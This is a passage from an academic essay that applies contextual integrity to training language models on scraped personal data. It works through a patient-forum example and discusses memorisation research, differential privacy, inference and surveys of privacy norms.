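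The sample policy mentions the purpose of a message, which is not among the five parameters. Anupam Datta, one of the computer scientists behind the formal model, has pressed Nissenbaum to add a parameter for use. Datta (2018), in *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, recalls that when his group formalised all of HIPAA and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers financial privacy, they found restrictions on what an organisation may do with information it already has. These restrictions are hard to express as norms about flows, because no information moves. In 2019 Nissenbaum wrote that she was "increasingly persuaded". She was troubled by company takeovers, through which a buyer can obtain data that the two firms could not properly have shared while they were separate.

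Roemmich, Martin and Schaub (2026), in *CA-CI*, make purpose a full sixth parameter. They describe an office AI assistant that summarises meetings and drafts e-mails. The employer keeps the system's stored representations of this work for security checks, and the same people later use them to estimate each employee's skills and productivity. The subjects and recipients are the same, and the other parameters may look unchanged too, but the employees are now being evaluated. In a talk on the framework, Roemmich and colleagues gave the example of customers' ratings of deliveries by the company Foodinho. Using the ratings to evaluate the service fits the marketplace they came from, but using them to evaluate an individual worker is ambiguous, so the assessor has to consider the risks and add safeguards such as a way to contest the score.

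Neither example clearly needs a sixth parameter. Contextual integrity has traditionally treated purpose as an optional transmission principle, such as "for treatment only", and a careful assessor could keep doing so. Some changes in purpose also change the recipient's role. When Foodinho uses a rating to judge a rider, it acts as an employer as well as a delivery service. The disagreement is then mostly about whether assessors will remember to ask about purpose if it has no parameter of its own.

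An assessment of AI training should record the purpose of a flow. A search company might have copied the thyroid forum in 2016 for its index, then decided years later to train a model on that index. No information has moved between parties since the first copy, so an assessor who looks only for new flows would find nothing to assess. The drawback is that purposes are hard to check. In Datta and colleagues' model, only a human can determine whether a message was really for treatment, so their audit software marks such facts as unknown and leaves them for a human auditor. "Training a general-purpose model" is also hardly a purpose, since it specifies so little about what anyone will do with the result.

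Roemmich and colleagues also add a second element, a minimum standard of dignity. They base it on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities that a dignified life requires, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation with others and control over one's environment. A flow is permissible only if it suits its context and pushes nobody below the threshold for any capability. They are responding to a warning from Michael Walzer, whose work on separate social spheres influenced Nissenbaum, that local moralities need a thin universal one beneath them. The standard is a firmer reply to the critical theorists than Nissenbaum's hope, because a norm could fail it even if everyone in the context accepted the norm. However, it will decide few ordinary cases of scraping, because one post in a training set seldom threatens anybody's capacity to live a dignified life.

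### A patient's post, before and after scraping

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu divide an assessment into four steps: map the flow, identify the established norm, look for a breach, and evaluate the breach. Mapping the flow for the thyroid post gives the following.

| Parameter | Members read the post | A developer trains on it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The woman, as a patient, and her sister, as a relative with a diagnosis | The same two people |
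| Sender | The woman, as a fellow patient | The forum's server, then Common Crawl |
| Recipient | Other patients, their families and passing readers | An AI developer, as the maker of a commercial product |
| Information type | Diagnosis, drug, moods, town, job | The same details, copied in bulk as samples of text |
| Transmission principle | Reciprocity: members tell their own stories in return | Automated copying, with no notice, no consent and nothing in return |
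| Purpose, if counted | Comfort and practical advice | Teaching a model to predict text |

If the model later repeats the post to someone, that is another flow with its own parameters, and the recipient might be the parent of one of the teacher's pupils.

For the second step, suppose members share the norm that people dealing with the illness may read one another's stories and use what they learn, but nobody may take the stories elsewhere for unrelated purposes. Surveys and observation could show whether real members hold this norm. If they do, the developer's copying departs from it in the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle.

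The breach looks real, though less flagrant than it would be on a private mailing list, and the developer has to justify it. The developer could dispute the breach because the forum has no login, its members know that strangers read it, and search engines had been copying it for years without protest. But the strangers whom members had in mind were mostly people with thyroid trouble, and search engines send such people to the forum, while training runs do not.

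In the first layer, the woman and her sister both face a small risk of exposure through the model. The forum's owner pays to serve the crawler's requests and may lose visitors who ask a chatbot instead. The developer gains very little from any one post, but a forum on a rare disorder may be one of the few places where anyone describes what the drug is like to take. Future patients who ask a chatbot about the drug, possibly including the woman, could get a much better answer. The combined benefits to many strangers could easily exceed the expected harm to the two sisters.

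The second layer considers how those gains and risks are distributed. The people whose illness makes their writing valuable bear the risk, while the developer collects the subscription revenue. The woman also had no say, which counts against the developer even if she comes to no harm. A defender can answer that a cheap chatbot most helps people who cannot afford a specialist, and that fairness to them matters too. That is a good argument for a model that contains information about the drug, but not for one that also contains the name of the town where a particular patient teaches.

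The forum exists to comfort patients and spread practical knowledge about living with the disorder. If members come to believe that companies take whatever they write, some will leave out the embarrassing symptoms, and others will move to closed groups where the newly diagnosed can't find them. The forum would help patients less, and later models would have less to learn from. This is Nissenbaum's argument about medical confidentiality applied to patients' talk among themselves. The developer can reply that a model spreads the same knowledge to far more patients than the forum ever reached, so training on the posts serves the forum's purpose even if it breaks the forum's norm. Reporting to public health officials overrides patients' wishes for a similar reason. But those officials have a duty to protect health and receive only the information they need for it, while the developer has no such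 duty and takes all the posts.

On balance, the established norm is preferable to the scrape as it stands, mainly because most of the medical benefit would remain without the harmful parts. A developer who asked the forum's owner first, accepted a refusal, and removed the town, the job and the sister before training would have a much better case. Nissenbaum recommends this kind of adjustment, in which regulators or designers change one parameter and leave the rest of the flow alone. The judgement against the original scrape also depends on a prediction that members would write less if they knew about it. If members of such forums were well aware of the scraping and kept posting just as before, the third layer would support the developer's case, and the established norm would be much harder to defend.

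## Problems in applying contextual integrity to model training

The case against scraping the thyroid forum assumes that a developer who trains on a post has received information from someone. Developers can dispute this because Nissenbaum's theory judges flows of information from one party to another, and no information passes to anyone when a company's computers adjust a model's parameters.

### Whether training is a flow

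One reply is that the flow took place earlier, when the developer downloaded the post from Common Crawl, just as a neighbour who opens someone else's letter has received its contents even if he never repeats them. Nissenbaum does not require a recipient to read the information, so it doesn't matter that nobody at the company reads the post. She holds that recording and storing the contents of a shopper's trolley affects privacy differently from ten people glancing at it on ten occasions. The developer becomes a recipient as soon as it has a stored copy, because that copy can be searched, combined or sold later.

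The opposing view is that statistical learning discloses nothing. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes lawsuits in which authors call the models giant copy machines and technology companies reply that models contain only "statistical correlations". If the companies are right, training on the thyroid post is like counting how often its words occur together, and the teacher loses nothing unless the model later repeats what she wrote.

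Both views can be correct because they concern different stages. Contextual integrity applies to scraping because the data is downloaded, whatever happens during training. But some developers already hold the data, as Meta holds its users' posts and chatbot companies hold conversations, so they receive no new copy from outside. To object in those cases, an assessor has to treat the change of purpose as a breach in itself or show empirically that the trained model passes the information on.

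### What models retain

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a piece of training text if its parameters store the text in some form. Someone extracts the text by getting the model to reproduce it in its outputs. A model can memorise a passage that nobody manages to extract.

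To measure memorisation, Cooper and colleagues used 200 books to test 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. Starting at every tenth character of each book, they gave the model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the individual tokens' probabilities, so a model that gives every correct token a 90% chance will reproduce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. By that measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including *1984*. Given the opening words of the first *Harry Potter* novel, it produced nearly the whole book. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) also reports extracting long passages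 of books from four commercial chatbots, which companies train not to recite copyrighted text.

Some other figures are less reliable. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that models given extra training could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper points out that this total counts any run of five matching words found in any of a hundred attempts at each excerpt, using prompts that summarise the excerpt in detail. Any fluent writer of English could produce a run like "two cups on the table". The usual minimum for a claim of extraction is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper accepts that the paper also found genuine matches hundreds of words long.

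A better way to rule out coincidence is to compare the model's performance on text it has seen with its performance on similar text it hasn't. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, using Wikipedia and OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. The model correctly completed 7.54% of ten-token endings from articles in its training data and about 1.8% from articles written too late to be included. So roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was good guessing. The same kind of comparison on books supported the conclusion that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some passages even though its probability of producing them was as low as about 10⁻²⁷, far too low for anyone to extract them by repeated prompting.

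None of this shows how often models memorise posts like the teacher's. Her post may appear online only once, unlike famous novels, which are widely copied and quoted, but its unusual subject may raise the risk of memorisation. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites an attack on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that recovered a person's full name, address and phone number. It also cites a model trained on clinical notes. More than 4% of the sentences that model generated with a patient's name also contained one of that patient's real conditions. By the 2026 standard, the 4% figure is hard to interpret, because many hospital patients have high blood pressure and a guess would often be right.

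The 37-word minimum doesn't suit privacy, since a name and a diagnosis fit into five words. The comparison method would work better. A tester could calculate how strongly the model associates the teacher's pseudonym with her drug, then do the same for N similar patients whose posts the model never saw. If m of those patients score at least as high as she does, the test gives

p = (1 + m) / (N + 1)

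When none of 99 comparison patients scores as high, p is 0.01, which is good evidence that the model retained something from her post. A high p would not show that the model retained nothing, because a different prompt might still elicit the information.

The companies' description of training is accurate for much of the training data, but not all of it. A developer who publishes the parameters of a model that has memorised a post passes that post, in encoded form, to everyone who downloads them. If the developer keeps the parameters private, there is only a chance of disclosure, which may be one in three or negligible. Contextual integrity has no rule for information flows that may never happen, though an assessor can weigh the risk along with the other interests at stake.

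### A model for every context

Contextual integrity ties every norm to a social context, which makes it hard to apply to a chatbot that explains blood tests, drafts contracts and helps with homework. Unlike a hospital's record system, which belongs to health care, such a chatbot has no single context. Nissenbaum wrote in *Privacy in Context* that her approach offers no substantive prescriptions for general families of technologies.

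In early 2022, Brown and colleagues proposed that a language model preserves privacy only if a person's information can never appear, or be inferred, outside the context where that person expected it to stay. They argued that neither of the main technical protections could achieve this.

Brown and colleagues first examined deleting private passages. In their example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, Bob asks who will get custody of the children, and Bob later texts Charlie about the divorce. Deleting Alice's messages would still leave the divorce evident from Bob's messages to her and to Charlie. Brown and colleagues thought software would struggle to detect that the custody question reveals the divorce. Current models would have little trouble doing so. But no model can determine from the text alone whether Charlie was supposed to know, so that part of the argument still holds.

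They also considered differential privacy, a method of adding noise during training so that no single record makes much difference to the result. If D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, and A is the training procedure, then for any set S of possible models:

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

A small ε means that an observer can hardly tell whether the record was included. But the guarantee covers individual records, and a secret can appear in more than one. If ten posts mention the sister's diagnosis, the bound rises from e^ε for one post to e^(10ε) for all ten together. When ε is 1, that is an increase from about 2.7 to about 22,000. Brown and colleagues also argue that sharing a secret widely does not make it less sensitive. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore finance, for a year before publication, and their sources needed protection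 throughout.

Brown and colleagues concluded that developers should train only on text its authors explicitly meant for the public, and adapt a model to someone's private data only if that person alone will use the model. This rule would exclude leaked e-mails and probably the thyroid forum. But because it depends on the author's intention, it would allow training on a post that someone wrote to make an ex-partner's home address public. The rule also divides text into public and non-public, although Brown and colleagues insist elsewhere that privacy is not binary.

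Developers did not adopt the rule and kept training on web crawls, while most researchers who took up contextual integrity studied instead what chatbots and software agents disclose to others. Doubts about the theory have also grown among its supporters. PrivaCI (2025) reports that a shared claim in the theory papers at their annual symposium in Brussels was that AI and online platforms "destabilize the very notion of context". One speaker, Armen Khatchatourov, complained that engineers treat context as something a system can detect and switch between, when people should negotiate its boundaries themselves. A year later, according to PrivaCI (2026), participants repeatedly asked whether contextual integrity was enough for data that moves so freely between settings.

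In *Technology as uncharted territory*, the philosopher Alexander Mussgnug (2025) argues that general-purpose models make contextual integrity more demanding, not obsolete. Mussgnug compares a model to a person who works in a hospital, goes to church and takes part in politics, and who is still bound by the norms of each setting. Developers whose models serve schools and clinics should likewise respect the norms of both or justify departing from them.

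That answer works well for a model in use, but pretraining happens before anyone knows where the model will be used. For training, it makes more sense to apply the norms of the place the text came from. The developer then needs no context of its own. The assessor treats it as a recipient, "the maker of a product for every purpose", and asks whether the source's norms allow such a recipient. The norms of an encyclopaedia whose contributors write for anyone may well allow it, but those of a forum where patients share stories only with people affected by the illness do not.

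The same difficulty arises when the assessor evaluates the breach. Nissenbaum gives special weight to whether a flow serves the purposes of its context. If the thyroid posts help a chatbot answer patients' questions, that counts as a benefit to health care. If they mostly help it write better contracts, that counts only as an ordinary gain to somebody's interests. Nobody can predict how one post's benefits will divide between health care and other uses.

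### Facts that nobody disclosed

A model can also produce personal facts that were never in its training data. For example, a pupil's parent might paste the pseudonymous thyroid post into a chatbot and ask who wrote it. The model might combine the town with a school's staff page and a local news story and correctly name the teacher, even though no single page it learned from revealed who wrote the post.

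Nissenbaum calls this process a data food chain, in which new facts higher up are derived from given facts lower down. In the 1980s, US officials compared lists of welfare recipients and federal employees and found people on both, who might be committing fraud. Later, the retailer Target inferred which customers were pregnant from purchases such as shampoo and vitamins. Companies usually defend such practices by arguing that they obtained the original data legitimately, that the data is theirs to analyse, and that drawing inferences is merely thinking. On this view, the rules for data about shampoo and vitamin purchases also apply to the inference that a customer is pregnant.

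Nissenbaum rejects this view. If the norms let Facebook learn a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, then learning it by analysing the user's friends is still a prima facie violation. She compares inference to making a fertiliser bomb. The Oklahoma City bombers used about as much fertiliser as a 12.5-acre cornfield needs, but nobody would defend building the bomb because its ingredients were harmless and easy to buy. Likewise, permission to use data does not settle whether someone may infer a new fact from it. The rules for that fact have to come from evaluating its own flow, including who learns it, on what terms, and with what consequences.

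Sometimes that evaluation also justifies restricting the ingredients. In 2011 the US government proposed registering buyers of larger amounts of ammonium nitrate, and Americans came to guard their Social Security numbers once they saw how thieves used them. But Nissenbaum doesn't claim that the norms for a product always apply to its ingredients either.

Her position works well for the chatbot. The parent should not get the teacher's name, even if the developer was entitled to train on the staff page and the news story. It is less useful for choosing training data, because almost any page could contribute to some inference. Restricting sources is worthwhile when a few of them, such as a leaked list matching usernames to real names, would cause most of the harm. Otherwise, it is better to intervene at the output.

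There is some evidence that people judge inferences separately from the data behind them. In a survey of 598 people that Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi presented at the 2026 symposium, participants found it more appropriate to pass on AI-generated information about someone's present than predictions about the distant future. The researchers described all the uses as serving the public interest, so attitudes to commercial uses may differ.

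Inference remains a gap in Nissenbaum's account. When Target infers that a customer is pregnant, nobody has sent that information, so the sender parameter is empty. There is a clear flow only when Target tells an advertiser or posts the customer a coupon for nappies. A rule about use would cover the inference more naturally than a rule about flows.

### Whether tokens are meaningless signals

Nissenbaum uses the term "data primitives" for the lowest level of data, such as mouse clicks, satellite coordinates and motion sensor readings. Primitives become meaningful only when someone interprets them, as when someone recognises a hollow in wet sand as an escaped prisoner's footprint. The norms of contextual integrity apply to meaningful information, such as diagnoses and addresses, so they do not cover primitives. A manufacturer of smart controls for large buildings insisted that privacy could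 not be designed into its system because the system recorded only temperature, light and motion. Yet such readings can reveal who is in which room. Nissenbaum admits that primitives are a harder challenge for her theory than inference is.

A developer might argue that tokens are also primitives, because software breaks the teacher's post into fragments and replaces each with a number, and the model processes only those numbers. Nissenbaum's examples seem to support this argument, since they include a word or phrase that gains significance only as part of a letter or a web search.

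Splitting text into tokens does not remove its meaning, because the tokens stay in order and software can turn them back into the original sentences exactly. The developer received meaningful sentences, whereas a motion sensor's readings may have no known personal meaning when a company collects them. Brown and colleagues define a token as a "useful semantic unit", though it may be a single character.

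The model's parameters are a more plausible case. They are billions of numbers, and nobody can identify which ones concern the teacher. If one company sells the parameters to another, an assessor will not find her diagnosis in what was transferred, although a suitable prompt might later produce it. Much of the information in the parameters may never be extracted, like the book passages that a model would produce once in 10²⁷ attempts.

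Nissenbaum does not claim to have solved the problem of primitives, but she refuses to wait until a breach is discovered. Companies that profit from inference usually have a good idea what they can infer, so she puts the burden on them to show that the results meet people's expectations and do no harm. For a model developer, that would mean testing before release what the parameters reveal about people in the training data. She has also worked with three colleagues on adding the "origin" of data to the theory, for cases where the type of information is no longer a useful guide. A rule based on origin could still apply to the thyroid post from the forum after it had been turned into tokens and parameters, if somebody had kept a record of where it came from.

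### When there is no norm yet

Nobody on the forum in 2016 had expectations about language models, so an assessor may find no established norm to compare training against. Nissenbaum lets the assessor evaluate the flow of information directly in such cases, but she concedes that this leaves her theory without a "quick assessment option". She thinks other theories that rely on social norms are no better in this respect.

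An established norm is evidence about which arrangements people with opposed interests can accept. Without one, the assessor has to predict how patients, forum owners and chatbot users will fare, and two careful assessors can easily make different predictions. The assessor also can no longer use the norm to decide who has to justify what. Nissenbaum partly solves this second problem by putting the burden of proof on data processors, but this new principle needs its own defence because there is no settled practice whose wisdom she could appeal to.

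Where no norm exists, companies can also try to create one that suits them. At the 2026 symposium, Noah Apthorpe of Colgate University described "context gaming", in which an organisation shapes people's expectations until a doubtful flow looks normal. A platform could announce AI training in a notice that few people read, wait two years and then point out that everyone knows about it. Apthorpe suggests also asking whether the data is necessary for the stated purpose, which is harder to influence by shaping expectations. This check is weak for general-purpose models, because a developer can nearly always say that more text makes a better model.

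People may also go along with a practice because they have no alternative. Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty interviewed nineteen American high school students, most of whom were comfortable with school software collecting their academic data. But the software was often compulsory, so their comfort may have been partly resignation. Participants in the discussion recorded by PrivaCI noted that when norms are still being negotiated, it is hard to tell whether contextual integrity describes the norms or prescribes them.

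Still, assessors should not be too quick to conclude that no norm exists, because norms usually cover more than the technology people had in mind. A man who tells a friend about his marriage "in confidence" has ruled out the friend repeating it on a podcast, even if neither of them has heard of podcasts. If forum members believed in 2016 that nobody should take their stories elsewhere for unrelated purposes, that norm covered AI training before anyone proposed it. The open cases are those where people had no view about reuse, or a view too vague to settle the matter, as is probably true of an old restaurant review.

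### Novels and code

Contextual integrity is a theory about personal information. Novelists and programmers may feel wronged when their books or code are used for training, but this use doesn't in itself pass on information about them. Most of the best measurements of memorisation concern material the theory does not cover, because researchers chose books with copyright lawsuits in mind. However, memoirs describe real people, and one of the items that attackers extracted from a language model was contact information a developer had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub.

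Mussgnug proposes to widen the theory beyond norms about information, which he argues are only one part of what sustains a context. Doctors, scientists and aid workers also have best practices, methods and standards of evidence, many learned from past failures. In his view, these deserve the same initial respect as norms about information, and a developer who breaks them should have to explain why.

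Mussgnug's examples come from mental health and international development. Psychiatrists diagnose by ruling out other conditions, and they consider how a label might affect the patient. An app that diagnoses depression from correlations does neither, and some patients then arrive at the clinic wanting only confirmation and medication. In development work, economists test whether a measure of poverty captures what it should and state its limits. Machine-learning researchers who estimate poverty from satellite images and phone records often fail to validate the measures they use to train their models. Mussgnug cites work showing that such models can underestimate extreme poverty, which matters if aid agencies use them to distribute money. He thinks AI ethics has encouraged this neglect by treating AI as a new moral problem that needs new principles, even though clinics and aid agencies already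 have rules that apply.

These cases all concern putting AI into a context, but the extended theory can also cover training, which takes material out of one. Novelists may borrow plots and imitate styles, but they may not pass off another writer's pages as their own. Many programmers share code on condition that others credit them or share their changes. Under the extended theory, a developer who strips the credits from shared code and trains on it has broken a norm of programming, whether or not copyright law permits it. Training a model on novels so that it learns how dialogue works looks much more like what novelists have always done than flooding the market with imitations of one living author does.

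This extension makes contextual integrity less precise. A norm about information has five parameters, and an assessor can check them one by one. A norm such as "rule out other conditions first" has no sender or recipient, so every context would need its own checklist. Professional customs also protect professionals, and a presumption in favour of established practice might have helped scribes resist printers. Mussgnug asks for professional customs to be respected, not deferred to, and accepts that AI can be an opportunity to discard bad conventions. But his argument gives an assessor little help in telling a hard-won standard from one that serves the profession's own interests, beyond asking whether it serves the purposes of the context. Anyone who finds the extension too loose can leave novels and code to copyright and labour law and use contextual integrity only for privacy.

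### The theory without its normative half

Researchers who apply contextual integrity to language models have mostly avoided these difficulties by using only part of it. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu checked nine such works against Nissenbaum's four theses. Seven specified all five parameters of a flow, but only one adopted her definition of privacy as appropriate flow. None used actual social norms as its standard or evaluated whether the norms were legitimate. All nine concerned chatbots or agents, so they did not address the morality of collecting training data.

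The researchers used substitutes for norms. Several used the text of laws such as HIPAA. Others asked survey participants or a few annotators what seemed appropriate, and in one case some of the authors made the judgements themselves. One team told its agent to share only what a task required, and another counted how many names and places leaked. The researchers often used "context" to mean the task at hand, such as planning a trip, rather than a sphere of social life.

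A benchmark needs a correct answer for every question, and a moral evaluation in three layers seldom supplies one. Three of the teams said openly that the legitimacy of norms was outside their scope, which is a reasonable way to divide up the work. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu do not call the results worthless, but they object to presenting them as tests of privacy in Nissenbaum's sense. They also found that none of the works fully checked whether a model's verdict changed when the question was reworded or the possible answers were reordered, so some of the verdicts may be unstable.

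The substitutes would mislead a developer deciding what to train on. HIPAA applies to hospitals, insurers and certain others that handle medical records, but not to an ordinary patient forum, so a filter built on it would let through the thyroid post, including the diagnosis. Surveys come closer to what forum members expect, but Shvartzshnaider and Duddu warn against treating preferences as norms. Doctors' duty to report infectious diseases can be a good norm even if many patients dislike it. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu recommend starting with survey answers, then having researchers, officials and industry discuss which norms are worth keeping. A filter has to judge billions of pages, too many to discuss individually, so somebody would have to settle the norms for whole classes of sites in advance.

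## How to find out which norms people hold

Anyone settling the norms for a whole class of websites must first find out what the people who write on them expect. Asking them is the obvious method, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Surveys regularly find that people care a great deal about privacy, yet the same people join loyalty schemes and fill in online forms without much hesitation. Martin and Nissenbaum (2016), in *Measuring Privacy*, reject the sceptics' conclusion that these people don't care that much about privacy. They argue that a question about "privacy" is ambiguous unless it specifies details such as who will receive the information and what for. A shopper can oppose data collection in general and still be happy for her supermarket to know what she buys there.

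### Rating random scenarios

Martin and Nissenbaum used factorial vignette surveys, which specify details such as the recipient and the purpose. Researchers write a short scenario, or vignette, with blanks for these details, and list the options for each blank. Software fills the blanks at random, and respondents rate the resulting scenarios. The researchers then use regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, to estimate how much each option raises or lowers the rating.

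Filling the blanks at random matters because the factors are linked in everyday life. Hospitals usually ask patients for consent and data brokers usually don't, so people who are angry at a broker could be objecting to the broker or to the lack of consent. If the software pairs both recipients with consent equally often, researchers can tell which one people object to.

Suppose members of the thyroid forum rate scenarios on a scale from 0 (completely inappropriate) to 100 (completely appropriate). In each scenario, a university researcher or an AI company copies the members' posts, with or without asking them first. The average ratings below are invented.

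| | University researcher | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Asks first | 80 | 70 |
| Doesn't ask | 50 | 20 |

The simplest regression adds up separate effects:

rating = b₀ + b₁ × company + b₂ × not asked + error

Here "company" is 1 for the AI company and 0 for the researcher, and "not asked" is 1 if the recipient doesn't ask and 0 if it does. With equal numbers of ratings in each cell, b₁ is the average rating for the company minus the average for the researcher, (70 + 20)/2 − (80 + 50)/2 = −20. Similarly, b₂ is (50 + 20)/2 − (80 + 70)/2 = −40. Failing to ask therefore lowers the average rating twice as much as being a company does. The starting value b₀ is 85. Researchers often add a term for each respondent, because some people give everything a low rating.

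This regression predicts 25 for a company that doesn't ask, but the members gave it 20. The error arises because the two factors work together: being a company costs 10 points if the recipient asks and 30 if it doesn't. Adding an interaction term reproduces the table exactly:

rating = 80 − 10 × company − 30 × not asked − 20 × (company × not asked)

Contextual integrity judges a flow by all its parameters together, so researchers have reason to expect interactions between them. But the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of factors, and testing them all will turn up some that appear only by chance, so many analyses leave most of them out.

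The size of an effect also doesn't show whether people accept a practice. If every rating in the table were 20 points lower, both effects would stay the same, but the rating for the AI company that asks first would fall from clear approval to 50, the neutral midpoint of the scale.

### Sensitive information and public records

In the 2016 study, Martin and Nissenbaum wrote scenarios that varied who received the data and how the recipients used it, and 569 people rated how well the scenarios met their privacy expectations. The researchers also repeated parts of two older kinds of survey. In one, people say how sensitive they consider various types of information. The other, by Alan Westin, sorts people into privacy fundamentalists, pragmatists and the unconcerned.

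People's judgements about sensitive information depended heavily on the recipient and the use, and much less on which of Westin's categories they belonged to. Even the "unconcerned" rated the scenarios, on average, as failing to meet their expectations, and all three groups largely agreed about what counted as a violation. This suggests that people may share norms even when they describe their attitudes to privacy very differently. Researchers can also use the method on a large scale. Martin reports a study of mobile phone data in which 1,915 respondents rated 77,480 scenarios, or about 40 each.

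Martin and Nissenbaum's next study, published in 2017, is more relevant to scraping because it concerned information that was already public. According to a summary in The Living Library, respondents judged how appropriate it was to use facts that American governments often hold in public records, such as voter registration, marital status, criminal standing and property ownership. The scenarios varied the recipient (such as a bank, an employer or a friend), the person the facts were about, and whether the facts came from that person, the government or a data broker. The summary presents the work as a study of the factors that shape people's judgements about such information. If people believed that anyone may use public information for anything, changing these details should not affect their ratings.

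### From tweets for researchers to posts for AI

Academics were collecting social media posts in bulk before language models were widely known. In July 2016, 268 people who mainly used public Twitter accounts, nearly all of them American, answered questions about research on tweets through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. Of these, 61% had not known that researchers used tweets. About 65% said that researchers should not be able to use tweets without the user's permission, but only 14% said outright that they would refuse if a university researcher asked to use one of their own.

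Their discomfort depended on how the study was done. Two thirds would be uncomfortable if nobody told them about it, and 64% if researchers used a tweet they had since deleted. Only 21% would be uncomfortable if their tweet was one of millions, compared with 47% if it was one of a few dozen. Only 17% would be uncomfortable if a computer program analysed the tweet and no human read it. By these standards, AI training is tolerable in some ways and objectionable in others. The thyroid post is one of billions and probably nobody at the company reads it, but nobody tells the woman it is being used, and old crawls keep it after she deletes it. People may also object more to a company building a commercial product than to a university.

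Very few surveys include direct questions about training AI on public posts. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports one that comes close, a 2025 survey of 212 members of the public and 76 people working on AI in universities or industry. Respondents said whether companies should be allowed to train models on public data without explicit consent. Among the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour, compared with 64% and 31% among the practitioners.

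The 90% figure probably overstates opposition in the general population. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a survey-exchange site, and most respondents were European. Of the public respondents, 83% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, and 56% saw no net benefit from it in any of the areas listed. People with such views might oppose training however developers obtained the data. Loakman and Lin also discuss the result mainly as a matter of copyright, so some respondents may have been thinking of novelists rather than patients. Above all, a single question about "public data" covers both bus timetables and bereavement threads, the kind of ambiguity Martin and Nissenbaum criticized. The survey is decent evidence that many people object to training without consent as a general policy, but it doesn't show which posts they would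 exempt.

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used vignettes to study a different source of training data, people's conversations with ChatGPT. Its 300 American respondents used ChatGPT regularly, and 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. In each scenario, someone shared the respondent's conversations with a third party. The researchers varied seven factors: the recipient, the recipient's country, the purpose, the kind of conversation, whether the user was asked or informed, whether the data was anonymised, and whether identifying details were removed. Each respondent rated 30 of the 10,080 possible scenarios.

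Respondents gave an average appropriateness rating of 37.6 out of 100. They rated "training future AI models" 0.4 points below "improving user experience with AI", a difference well within the margin of error. The country, the kind of conversation and the recipient also made no detectable difference, and respondents rated an insurance company about the same as a hospital. Ratings fell by about 4 points if users were not informed, by 2 if identifying details stayed in, and by just over 1 if the data was not anonymised.

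Tran and colleagues conclude that users care more about procedural safeguards than about who gets the data. But the safeguards made little difference. Even with all of them in place, the predicted rating for a US hospital using the data to improve the user experience was only about 41. Ratings were about as high when users were informed as when they were asked for consent, so the result supports informing people at least as much as asking them. The ratings may be similar partly because, in the scenarios, users were asked for consent, but it wasn't stated that they gave it.

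Another surprise is that the recipient made no difference, since it mattered a great deal in Martin and Nissenbaum's study. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may regard any sharing of chatbot data as a problem. Respondents may instead have skimmed, since they read 30 nearly identical paragraphs as part of a longer survey that half of them finished within 17 and a half minutes. The researchers also did not test how purpose interacts with consent, so they could have missed a pattern in which people accept AI training if asked first and reject it otherwise.

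People showed much clearer preferences about their own posts. After Meta announced in June 2024 that it would train AI on users' posts and photos, Gómez Ortega, Morales Ornelas and Genç (2025) interviewed 20 Latin American Instagram users for *Surrendering to Powerlesness*. Half of them lived in the European Union and half in Latin America. The researchers picked examples from each participant's account, including posts in which others had tagged them, and asked how acceptable it was for Meta to train on each one.

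Participants mostly accepted training on landscapes, food, pets and comments like "congratulations", and on posts they had made for a professional audience. They objected to the use of recognisable faces, intimate posts and photos they had put creative work into, and most consistently to the use of posts showing other people, especially children and the dead. One woman would not allow a family photo to be used because nobody had asked her mother and grandparents. Their interests resemble those of the sister in the thyroid post. Some participants also doubted that accepting Instagram's terms in 2011 could count as agreeing to a use announced in 2024.

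Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these views are. The researchers also explained Meta's policy during the interviews and helped participants who wanted to opt out, which may have encouraged objections. Still, these distinctions are more useful than the 90% figure for designing a filter, because software can look for faces, children and names of third parties, and the interviews suggest what to filter first. They also suggest that surveys should show people real posts where possible, since most people have firmer opinions about a particular family photo than about "social media data".

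### Resignation

People may expect companies to take their data only because companies have done so for years. If norms come from expectations, a company could then make its own behaviour legitimate by ignoring people's wishes for long enough. The Instagram interviews show that this worry is real. One participant told Gómez Ortega and colleagues, "I don't like it. But I have to accept it." Another compared using Meta's products to climbing into a flimsy boat during a storm because the alternative was to drown.

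The word "expect" can mean two things. I may expect my neighbour to play loud music tonight, in the sense that I predict it, while expecting better of him. Researchers can ask about the two separately. The respondents to Tran and colleagues' survey doubted that their chatbot conversations would stay private, but still rated sharing them as inappropriate. Researchers studying norms should therefore ask whether a practice is appropriate, not whether it would surprise anyone. In 2016, Martin and Nissenbaum asked whether scenarios met people's privacy expectations, which is more ambiguous than their later question about appropriateness.

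People's behaviour is an even less reliable guide to their norms than their predictions are. *Breaking the Privacy Paradox* points out that market behaviour may not reflect consumers' approval of firms that follow ethical norms. For example, people who stay on Instagram because their relatives are there are not endorsing AI training by staying.

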